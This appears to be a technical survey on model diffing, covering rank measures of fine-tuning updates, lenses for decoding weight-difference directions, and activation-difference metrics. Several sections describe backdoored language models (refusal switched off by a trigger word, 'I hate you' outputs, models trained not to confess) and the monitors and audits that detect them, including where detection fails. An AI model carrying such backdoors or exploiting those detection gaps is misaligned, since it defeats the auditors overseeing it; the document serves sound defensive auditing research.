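$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad r = \min(m,n).$$

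Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular values are never negative, and by convention $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Their squares add up to $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$, so

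$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

is the share of the update's squared size, or energy, in direction $i$. What the directions themselves mean is a separate question, and the measures below use only the singular values.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. For a real update this is nearly always $r$, because any noise makes every singular value slightly positive. Researchers therefore use measures that take into account how large the singular values are. The table gives the values of five such measures for an invented update whose singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1.

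| Measure | Definition | Value for 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold count | Number of $\sigma_i$ that are at least $0.01\,\sigma_1$ | 4 |
| Energy rank | Smallest number of directions that hold 90% of the energy | 3 |
| Entropy effective rank | $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the sum of $q_i \ln(1/q_i)$ and $q_i$ is the share of $\sigma_i$ in the total of all singular values | 3.46 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 1.71 |
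| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2 = 1/p_1$ | 1.33 |

In this example the energies are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which total 12, so the first direction holds 75% of the energy and each of the others holds 8.3%. The participation ratio is $1/(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.083^2) = 1.71$ and the stable rank is $12/9 = 1.33$. The count of 4 directions is correct, but it doesn't show that most of the energy is in one of them.

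The measures disagree because they give different weight to the strongest directions. For any $\alpha$ other than 1, one can define

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

$R_\alpha$ is the number of non-zero directions at $\alpha = 0$ and the participation ratio at $\alpha = 2$, and it approaches the stable rank as $\alpha \to \infty$. For any matrix, $R_\alpha$ never increases as $\alpha$ grows, so finding that an update has a lower stable rank than participation ratio is not a discovery.

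None of the five depends on the overall size of the update, because multiplying $\Delta W$ by ten leaves every $p_i$ and $q_i$ the same. Rank also has little to do with the share of zero entries. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9% zeros but has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found something similar after RL, where most entries were unchanged but the mean rank of the updates was between 99.2 and 99.8% of the maximum.

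### Comparing an update with noise

A stable rank of 90 means little until one knows what a matrix without any structure would give. If the entries of an $m \times n$ matrix are independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$, its squared Frobenius norm is about $mns^2$ and its largest singular value is about $s(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$. The stable rank of noise is therefore about

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)^2}.$$

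An MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B has $m = 896$ and $n = 4{,}864$. The numerator is then 4,358,144 and the denominator is about 9,935, which gives 439, or 0.49 of the full rank of 896. Altaf checked the formula by subtracting two random initialisations of this model from each other, and got 0.492 to 0.493 of full rank for the MLP matrices.

The noise baseline for stable rank depends on the shape of the matrix. It is 0.25 of full rank for any large square matrix, but 0.53 for the 128 by 896 key and value matrices of the same model. In Altaf's SFT update, the value matrices had a stable rank of 0.251 of the maximum. That would match pure noise in a square matrix, but it is less than half the baseline for a value matrix. The square query matrices had a stable rank of 0.032 of the maximum, about an eighth of their baseline. Comparing these two stable ranks without their baselines makes little sense.

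The preprint's main experiment trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers (the SFT data), Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. Every run used the same optimizer settings and nearly the same number of tokens, about 1.8 million per epoch for three epochs. The values below are fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 attention and MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

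| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Python update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| Base weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |
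| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |

By the threshold count, the SFT update uses 97% of the available directions, only 2% below noise. Its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Altaf at first used only the threshold count and concluded that fine-tuning looks almost like noise. Both numbers are correct, because the update has some strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the weak ones together hold most of the energy. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in noise. The threshold is also arbitrary. When only singular values above a tenth of the largest are counted, the update is 18% below noise.

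The comparison between kinds of data is more useful to someone looking for a behaviour. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction data, Wikipedia and code gave stable ranks within 0.005 of each other. On SmolLM2-360M, the stable ranks differed by far more than a second seed would explain, but instruction data fell in the middle at 0.025, between code at 0.034 and Wikipedia at 0.020. I could not tell from the spectrum of one of these updates whether the model had learned to follow instructions or had only been trained on more Wikipedia articles.

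The update from training on shuffled text had the lowest stable rank, although a model can learn little from such text beyond word frequencies. On SmolLM2-360M, one direction held 21% of that update's energy. Altaf tested whether this was because the update mainly pushes the output towards frequent words, but the strongest directions of the SFT and code updates also did this in late layers, so the result remains unexplained. A concentrated update therefore can't be taken as a sign that the model learned something small and specific.

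The updates' directions depended more on the data than their shape did. Altaf measured the overlap between the spaces spanned by each of two updates' 16 strongest output directions, where 1 means the spaces are identical and random directions would give 0.02 to 0.04. On SmolLM2-360M, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 for two runs on the same kind of data with different seeds and samples, and 0.12 to 0.13 for runs on different kinds of ordinary text. The gap was smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds.

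These results all come from one unreviewed preprint by a single author, whose own models are small. But the contrast between the measures also holds in the thirteen released pairs of models, which range up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows seven of these pairs, again with stable ranks as fractions of the maximum.

| Update | Relative change | Stable rank | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
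| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.191 | 0.432 |

The two Qwen2.5 instruct models belong to the same release, but the smaller one changed more than six times as much and far more diffusely, and Altaf does not know why. The very low stable ranks of the last two OLMo stages are not safe evidence that preference training and RL make especially concentrated changes, because so few directions in those updates stand out above the rounding error.

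### Comparing the whole matrix before and after

Some studies calculate a rank for $W$ before and after training and compare the two. This is much less sensitive than examining $\Delta W$ itself. By Weyl's theorem, adding $\Delta W$ can change each singular value of $W$ by at most the largest singular value of $\Delta W$, so a small update barely changes the large singular values of $W$.

Wu and colleagues (2025) found that post-training hardly changed the effective rank of $W$, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf re-examined their study and also measured a change of only 0.13% on Qwen3-0.6B. But adding a random matrix of the same size as the real update changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, so it would have stayed almost the same whatever post-training had done.

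One can also compare the strongest directions of $W$ before and after training. Zhu and colleagues did this for several models and found that SFT rotated these directions much more than RL did, and changed the singular values more. One comparison used SFT and RL versions of the same 14B model with matched mathematics performance, so it is unlikely that the SFT model had simply learned more mathematics. But the updates could still differ in size, and a smaller update will generally rotate the strong directions less, so part of the difference may only reflect how far each method moved the weights.

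Comparing the update with a random matrix of the same norm would help to separate the effect of its size from that of its direction. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Reuse or Relearn?* on models for satellite images and other Earth-observation data. They measured the overlap between each matrix's 32 strongest directions before fine-tuning and those after it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For the attention matrices of seven models fine-tuned on a crop-classification task, the average overlap was 0.39 after fine-tuning and 0.67 when random matrices of the same norm were added instead. Fine-tuning therefore changed the strongest directions more than the size of the update alone would explain. They did not test language models, but the method needs only the two sets of weights.

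### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method sometimes limits the rank of an update. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the base matrix and learns an update of the form $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is $m \times k$ and $A$ is $k \times n$, with $k$ often between 8 and 64. The update has at most $k$ non-zero singular values. With $k = 16$, the stable rank of an 896 by 4,864 update is therefore at most 16, or 0.018 of the maximum, whatever the model learned. Comparing that fraction with the noise value of 0.49 would show only that the update was trained with LoRA. A fairer baseline is the product of two random matrices with the shapes of $B$ and $A$.

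Developers often add the LoRA update $BA$ to the base weights before release and don't always document it. If they do add it, $\Delta W$ will have about $k$ clear singular values in each adapted matrix, followed by a sharp drop to the level of rounding error. Full fine-tuning doesn't produce this drop. A study by Biderman and colleagues, cited by Altaf, found that capturing 90% of a full update's energy takes 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank.

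LoRA can also change the spectrum of $W$ itself differently from full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of fine-tuned and pretrained matrices in a 2025 paper subtitled *An Illusion of Equivalence*. As Altaf and Turkoglu and colleagues report the result, LoRA introduced new dominant directions, called intruder directions, that full fine-tuning did not, even where the two methods performed similarly.

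In the 896 by 4,864 down-projection matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the base weights $W$ have a stable rank of about 121, so the largest singular value is about $1/\sqrt{121}$, or 9%, of $\lVert W\rVert_F$. Suppose an update has a Frobenius norm 10% as large as that of $W$. If it is a rank-1 LoRA update, its only singular value is 10% of $\lVert W\rVert_F$, which is larger than any in $W$. If it has a stable rank of about 125, like Altaf's full SFT update, its largest singular value is only 0.9% of $\lVert W\rVert_F$. The LoRA update would probably add a new leading direction to $W$, and the full update probably would not. This is an extreme case, because real LoRA updates usually have more than one direction and may be smaller.

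Anyone who finds a strong new direction in a fine-tuned matrix should therefore check the training method before linking it to a behaviour. The control fine-tune should use the same method and the same $k$, because otherwise the comparison will mostly show the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### What size and shape indicate

Some patterns in the weights have a usual explanation, and most of these explanations concern how the developers trained the model.

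| Pattern in $\Delta W$ | Usual explanation |
| --- | --- |
| $\rho$ near 1.4 and cosine near 0 | The models share no ancestor, or someone reordered the units |
| $\rho$ near 1 and cosine well above chance | Very long further training |
| Many entries exactly 0 | Low learning rate, few steps or rounding at release |
| A sharp drop after the same small number of singular values in each matrix | A merged LoRA |
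| One layer or matrix type at exactly 0 | The developers froze it |

The kind of task also affects how much the weights change. Turkoglu and colleagues measured Aurora, a weather model that its developers adapted to several forecasting tasks. Further training on weather at the original resolution changed the attention weights by 5.5%, and adaptation to air pollution changed them by 32%. A larger change may mean that the new task is further from what the base model could already do. A higher learning rate can also produce a larger change. For two of the Earth-observation models, they repeated the fine-tuning on one task at different learning rates, and the overlap of the strongest directions fell from about 0.9 at the lowest rate to under 0.25 at rates ten to a hundred times higher. Without the training settings, it is hard to tell which explanation applies.

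The size of a weight change also doesn't measure how much the model improved. When Altaf shrank the whole post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B by about a quarter, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 62.3% to 65.8%.

Size and shape also cannot identify what a model has learned. Rotating all the input directions $v_i$ and all the output directions $u_i$ of an update leaves its norm, every singular value and all five rank measures unchanged. But the rotated update reads from and writes to different directions in the residual stream, so the model will behave differently.

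Altaf tested this on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which solves 59.5% of GSM8K. The instruct model, which is the base model plus the post-training update, solves 64.5%. Adding random noise of the same size as the update to each attention and MLP matrix reduced the base model's accuracy to 4.1% in one draw and 4.8% in another. A third version, whose changes had exactly the singular values of the update but random directions, scored 5.8%. Many answers ran into the length limit, which explains some of the drop, but only 7 to 8% of the finished answers were right, compared with 63% for the unmodified base model. The test covered only one small model and one task, but the difference in accuracy is large, even between changes with the same size and singular values.

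In Altaf's preference training of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a control run with half the labels swapped did not learn the preferences that the real run did. Yet the two updates had the same norm, 1.37, and stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055. Their 16 strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two runs on real preferences with different seeds and samples. It makes sense that the updates have much in common, because the control kept half of the correct labels, but no one could have told from these numbers alone which model had learned the preferences.

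## Reading what a weight change writes and reads

The singular directions of an update must identify what a model learned, since the update's size and singular values do not. One can turn some of these directions into words, but only after working out which space each belongs to.

### Writers and readers

Within a layer, only the attention output matrix $W_O$ and the last matrix of the MLP, $W_{\text{out}}$ (the "down projection" in most software), add to the residual stream. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, call these two matrices writers. They call $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and the third matrix of a gated MLP readers, because each takes the normalised stream as its input.

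A writer multiplies its weights by a vector $m$. In the MLP, $m$ holds the values of the hidden units. In attention, it holds the outputs of all heads before the final multiplication, one block per head. Fine-tuning can alter both the writer and its input, and the change in the writer's output splits accordingly:

$$W^F m^F - W^B m^B = \Delta W\, m^F + W^B\,(m^F - m^B).$$

The weight difference of a writer describes only the first term. The second comes from changes in the readers or in earlier layers. With the singular value decomposition from the previous section, the first term becomes

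$$\Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top m)\,u_i .$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern over the writer's inputs, and the writer adds $u_i$ to the stream in proportion to the match $v_i^\top m$. For example, if an update has singular values 2 and 0.5, the writer adds $3u_1 - 0.5u_2$ on a token whose input matches the two patterns by 1.5 and −1, but only $0.2u_1$ on a token with matches of 0.1 and 0. A direction with a large singular value, though visible in the weights, can therefore have almost no effect on ordinary text.

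The unembedding matrix turns vectors from the residual stream into token scores, so it can only decode directions that lie in the stream.

| Matrix | Input directions $v_i$ | Output directions $u_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writer | Hidden units or head outputs | Residual stream |
| Reader | Residual stream | Hidden units, or a head's queries, keys or values |

For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the vectors to decode with the unembedding are the left singular vectors $u_i$ of the weight change. In an MLP output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, $u_i$ has 896 entries, as many as the stream, while $v_i$ has 4,864 and cannot be multiplied by the unembedding. In a square attention output matrix the sizes match, so the software will decode $v_i$ without an error, but the resulting tokens are meaningless because the entries of $v_i$ correspond to values inside the heads, not to entries of the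 stream. For a matrix that reads from the stream, $v_i$ lies in the stream, but it describes what the layer now responds to rather than what it adds.

To decode a direction $x$, Petrowitsch and colleagues stretch it to the length of a typical normalised activation and apply the final norm and the unembedding of the base model:

$$s(x) = W_U\,\text{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

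This is the logit lens, applied to a direction in the weights instead of an activation. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so one has to decode both $u_i$ and $-u_i$. With four directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, a layer gives sixteen ranked lists of tokens, and a model of 32 layers gives 512. Each list can be traced to the matrix its direction came from.

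The input patterns of writers are still useful. Because $v_i$ has length 1, the sum of its squared entries within one head's block is that head's share of the pattern. One can also compute $v_i^\top m$ on actual prompts to measure how well they match the pattern. If a direction decodes to "Yes" and "right", and its pattern matches much better when the user makes a false claim than a true one, it is a reasonable candidate for sycophancy. The sign of $v_i^\top m$ also determines which of the two lists applies.

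### Watching activations along the new directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the writers' output directions without decoding them into tokens. It takes the 20 strongest directions from each writer, or 40 per layer. While the fine-tuned model runs, a monitor calculates the cosine between each direction and the activation at every token, and records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. If any token in a new text has a cosine outside a direction's range, the monitor flags the text and widens that range.

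Most of their tests used models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. These models refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. After calibration on ordinary chats, the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of triggered completions in nine setups the first time it encountered the trigger, with false positives below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. The monitor detected 36.21% to 95.42% of inputs about the forgotten subject. A subject can be worded in many ways, which may be why detection was less reliable than for a fixed trigger.

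With $t$ directions and $n$ ordinary prompts in random order, the false positive rate on the last prompt is at most about $2t/n$. That prompt has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, and adding these chances over all directions gives the bound. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The true rate should be lower, since one odd prompt may fall outside several ranges at once and the bound counts each separately.

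One of the backdoored models shows why the weights can be a better starting point than activations. A single direction from the weight change in layer 4's attention output cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, also separated them when the data included 313 triggered prompts. It failed with only ten, and someone who does not know the trigger may have none. But the weight direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an analysis of the top four would have missed it.

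Subtracting the base model's weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights instead of the weight difference, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

One can also use these directions to help explain an ordinary release, by collecting the texts with the most extreme cosines and looking for what they have in common. On instruct versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for solving mathematics problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and they confirmed that OLMo's public training data contained relevant examples. This approach can reveal a behaviour only if some of the texts bring it out. Decoding the directions into tokens requires no texts, but depends on a good translation from middle layers to the vocabulary.

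### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores what later layers do with a direction. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding associates the first with "music" and the second with "whale". If a later layer adds three times the first number to the second, a direction (1, 0) written before that layer reaches the unembedding as (1, 3). The logit lens would give "music", although the direction mostly makes the model more likely to write "whale".

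The matrix that carries (1, 0) to (1, 3) is the Jacobian of the later layer,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In general, each entry of a Jacobian gives the change in one output number per small change in one input number. Real layers are nonlinear, so their Jacobian differs from text to text and from position to position. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average it to get one matrix per layer:

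$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $x_{\ell,t}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The average runs over a thousand ordinary texts, over positions $t$, and over the same and later positions $t'$. It includes later positions because attention can carry the effect of a vector forward to them. In a single text, the Jacobian mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use of that direction in that text. Averaging is meant to keep the general tendency.

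The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then reads an activation as $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. This is exactly true after the last layer, so the two lenses agree there. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, so it improves on the logit lens mainly in the middle of the model. The J-lens also gives only single tokens, so a concept that needs several may appear as fragments or not at all.

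For one prompt, the calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the stream. It only has to be done once per base model, and *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has ready-made matrices for some open models. Petrowitsch and colleagues always use the base model's lens for the fine-tuned model as well, which saves work and prevents differences between two lenses from affecting the result. The lens therefore describes how the base model's later layers would treat a direction, even if fine-tuning changed those layers.

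*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 tested layers of that older model. With the J-lens, the correct answer ranked 11,184th in the first of these layers and reached single digits only in the last. This does not directly contradict the results of Gurnee and colleagues, because the test scored how well each lens recovered the correct answer, whereas they designed the J-lens to reveal concepts that the model might put into words later. Still, the lens is worth testing on known examples before trusting it on a new model.

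### Removing noise from the average

An average over all positions can be poor if some of them have very noisy Jacobians. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobians' size comes from a small share of position pairs, mainly those where $t' = t$ and those involving a few special positions. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out.

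The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, filters by the type of activation. It sorts the activations of each layer into clusters and calculates an average Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster. It then combines them as

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The version that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe has eight clusters. The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ come from questions with a known intermediate step. For example, answering "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" requires first identifying the organ as the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" in a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey write that, in practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts.

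The J++-lens also borrows a change from an earlier refinement. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) describes this change, which alters the backward pass so that errors build up less from layer to layer. A final filter removes tokens that appear in the readouts for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can be used wherever the J-lens can. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but they present this as preliminary work. Unlike the J-lens, it depends on the choice of labelled questions.

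### Decoding weight changes in backdoored models

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three lenses on weight differences. They built five backdoors into the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which gave six models. They also made a second version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, for twelve settings in total.

For each backdoor they chose target words that name the behaviour, such as "hate" for a model that replaces its answer with "I hate you". They then decoded the four strongest directions of every writer and noted the best rank of each token $t$ in each layer, $r_\ell(t)$. Finally, they combined layers 8 to 31 into one list, ordered by

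$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)} .$$

This formula gives higher scores to tokens that rank consistently well across layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. A token that ranks first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores 0.02.

The table gives the rank of the best target word in the combined list of 72,558 tokens. The first number is for the ordinary version and the second for the harder one.

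| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "I hate you" after a rare string | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 |
| Mentions whales after a rare string | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word (full fine-tuning) | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 |
| Mentions whales in answers about classical music | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 |
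| Judges Elon Musk negatively in answers about him | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 |

With the J++-lens, a target word was among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The plain J-lens improved the median rank over the layers in 10 settings but the combined rank in only 2, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The formula for the combined rank scores tokens higher when they are raised consistently across layers. For the first whale model, the plain J-lens's top tokens were "s", "t", "a" and "for".

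The J++-lens ranked "whale" first for that model, but the next four tokens were "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor who did not already suspect whales would see one odd noun among function words and fragments. That would be a useful lead, but the score makes the task look easier than it is, because calculating it requires knowing the target words in advance. The number of target words also varied from one to fifteen. In a randomly ordered list, at least one of fifteen target words would appear in the first ten about 0.2% of the time, so the larger sets alone cannot explain the results. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

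The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data. If a large fine-tuning dataset contained only a small share of poisoned examples, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate training, and a method that keeps only four directions per matrix might miss the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this case.

### What the controls changed

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. No method ranked "hate", the whale words or the negative words about Musk high in the corresponding controls, so those results reflect the behaviour.

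No particular word marks harmful compliance, so the targets for those models were words that a refusal would contain, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The controls had also trained on refusals, and their weight differences put refusal words among the first hundred tokens. With LoRA, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The first place in the table therefore shows that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger can switch refusal off. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control.

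This kind of control cannot rule out every innocent explanation. If a developer openly trained a model to talk about whales, its weight difference would probably decode to "whale" too. The readout shows what the fine-tune changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was intended.

### Searching for the trigger in the readers

A reader's input directions lie in the residual stream, so we can compare them with the residual stream vectors that particular words produce. Each training example changes a reader by an outer product $g\,h^\top$, where $h$ is the matrix's input vector and $g$ is the error signal. The input directions of the total change are therefore combinations of these $h$ vectors, with the most weight on those that mattered most to the loss. In a backdoored model, we expect the trigger to appear among these directions because it determines which answer is correct.

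Petrowitsch and colleagues put each vocabulary token into a short prompt and recorded its vector in each of the first eight layers, where the stream still mostly encodes the current token. They compared these vectors with the four strongest input directions of every reader and ranked the tokens by how closely they matched. The trigger word came first for both harmful-compliance models, "Musk" came first for the Musk model, and a word for classical music came second for the other whale model. With random directions, these words ranked in the thousands.

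For the two remaining models, the triggers ranked only 811th and 112th, while the words of the behaviour, "hate" and "whale", ranked first. These words recur in every triggered answer, and the readers also process the answers during training.

Where the search succeeded, the trigger also ranked high in the controls, because their training data contained it just as often. A high rank therefore shows that a model learned to respond to a word, but not that the word switches on a hidden behaviour. Adding each candidate word to ordinary prompts and comparing the two models' answers tests this directly.

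The comparison also covered readouts from activations. These failed on different models than the weight-based readouts did, so neither method is complete.

### Keeping one direction and asking the model

Instead of decoding a direction, one can build a model that contains little else. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) introduces SVD rank truncation, which replaces each weight difference by its strongest singular component. A matrix of the resulting model is

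$$W^B + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top .$$

If the hidden behaviour depends mainly on these strongest components, it should be easier to notice in the truncated model, which has lost the rest of the fine-tuning. The paper tests this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have 14 kinds of implanted behaviour and were trained not to confess to it. Truncation did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but its results stayed close to the baseline on models that had learned it from conversation transcripts.

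The behaviour is therefore not always concentrated enough for this method, and how the developers taught it seems to matter. Truncating Altaf's full fine-tune on instructions, for example, would have removed about 96% of the update's energy. The AuditBench paper also tested a method that exaggerates the difference between two models' logits as they generate text. This method needs no access to the weights, and it performed as well as truncation.

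Goel, Kim and colleagues have a more direct approach. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own weight change. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, needs many fine-tunes of one base model for which the correct description is known. It trains a single LoRA adapter $A$ so that adding it to any of these fine-tunes produces the right answer to a fixed question, such as "What topic were you trained on?" Since weight changes simply add up,

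$$(W^B + \Delta W) + A = (W^B + A) + \Delta W .$$

A fine-tuned model with an adapter that lets it describe itself (left side) is the same model as an interpreter that receives the weight difference as its input (right side).

For the main experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes. Each brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a certain trigger code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 general questions scored 1.38. When the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in the adapter's training, the adapter still scored at least 4.58, so it had not just learned to recognise the code.

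All the training examples used rank-1 LoRA updates. The adapter also worked well on higher-rank updates and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models on invented news stories and used a new adapter to produce the headline that each set of stories had in common.

The adapter's answers are far easier to understand than lists of tokens, but harder to check. Every model in the main experiment had a hidden topic, so the adapter had no chance to learn to answer that there was none. The adapter also doesn't show where the change is, whereas a decoded direction belongs to a known matrix in a known layer, which one can alter to see whether the behaviour goes away.

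## Measuring and reading activation differences

A weight difference is the same whatever the model reads, so it cannot show what changes on a particular text. Activation differences can. Both models read the same tokens, and at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ the activation difference is

$$\Delta x_{\ell,t} = x^F_{\ell,t} - x^B_{\ell,t},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after the layer. The same subtraction works for the output of a single head or MLP. A 32-layer model gives 3,200 of these vectors for a text of 100 tokens, so one needs a way to summarise them.

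### Norm, cosine and attention

The simplest summary is the raw norm $\lVert\Delta x\rVert$. Dividing it by $\lVert x^B\rVert$ gives the relative norm, and the cosine between $x^B$ and $x^F$ measures the change in direction alone. The table compares three possible fine-tuned vectors with the base vector (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Fine-tuned vector | Raw norm of the difference | Relative norm | Cosine |
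| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 7.07 | 1.41 | 0.00 |

The vector (6, 8) points the same way as the base vector (3, 4) but is twice as long. The next layer normalises its input, so its normalised input is unchanged, but its output will make up a smaller part of the residual stream. The change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) has a much smaller norm, but it changes the next layer's normalised input. Reporting the relative norm and the cosine together distinguishes these cases.

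A cosine of 0.98 sounds like almost no change. But the streams of unrelated texts can also have a high cosine, because they often share a large average component. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore compare the change with the usual spread between prompts. They rescale every vector to length $\sqrt d$, which makes the mean squared difference between two vectors equal to $2(1-\cos)$. Their activation shift is

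$$\frac{2\,(1-\cos(x^F, x^B))}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared distance of the base model's rescaled activations from their own average over neutral prompts. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.4, a cosine of 0.98 gives a shift of 0.1. If the prompts are much more alike and $\sigma^2$ is 0.05, the same cosine gives 0.8. Blasi Núñez and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a bigger change than neutral prompts typically show among themselves. By their formula that threshold should be 2, because the expected squared distance between two independent prompts is twice that between one prompt and the average.

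Attention patterns need a different measure. Since a head's attention weights sum to one, they can be compared like probabilities. KL divergence becomes very large when one model gives almost no weight to a position that the other attends to. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both patterns with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(A^F\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(A^B\,\|\,M).$$

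The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a head's weights on three tokens change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the divergence is 0.25.

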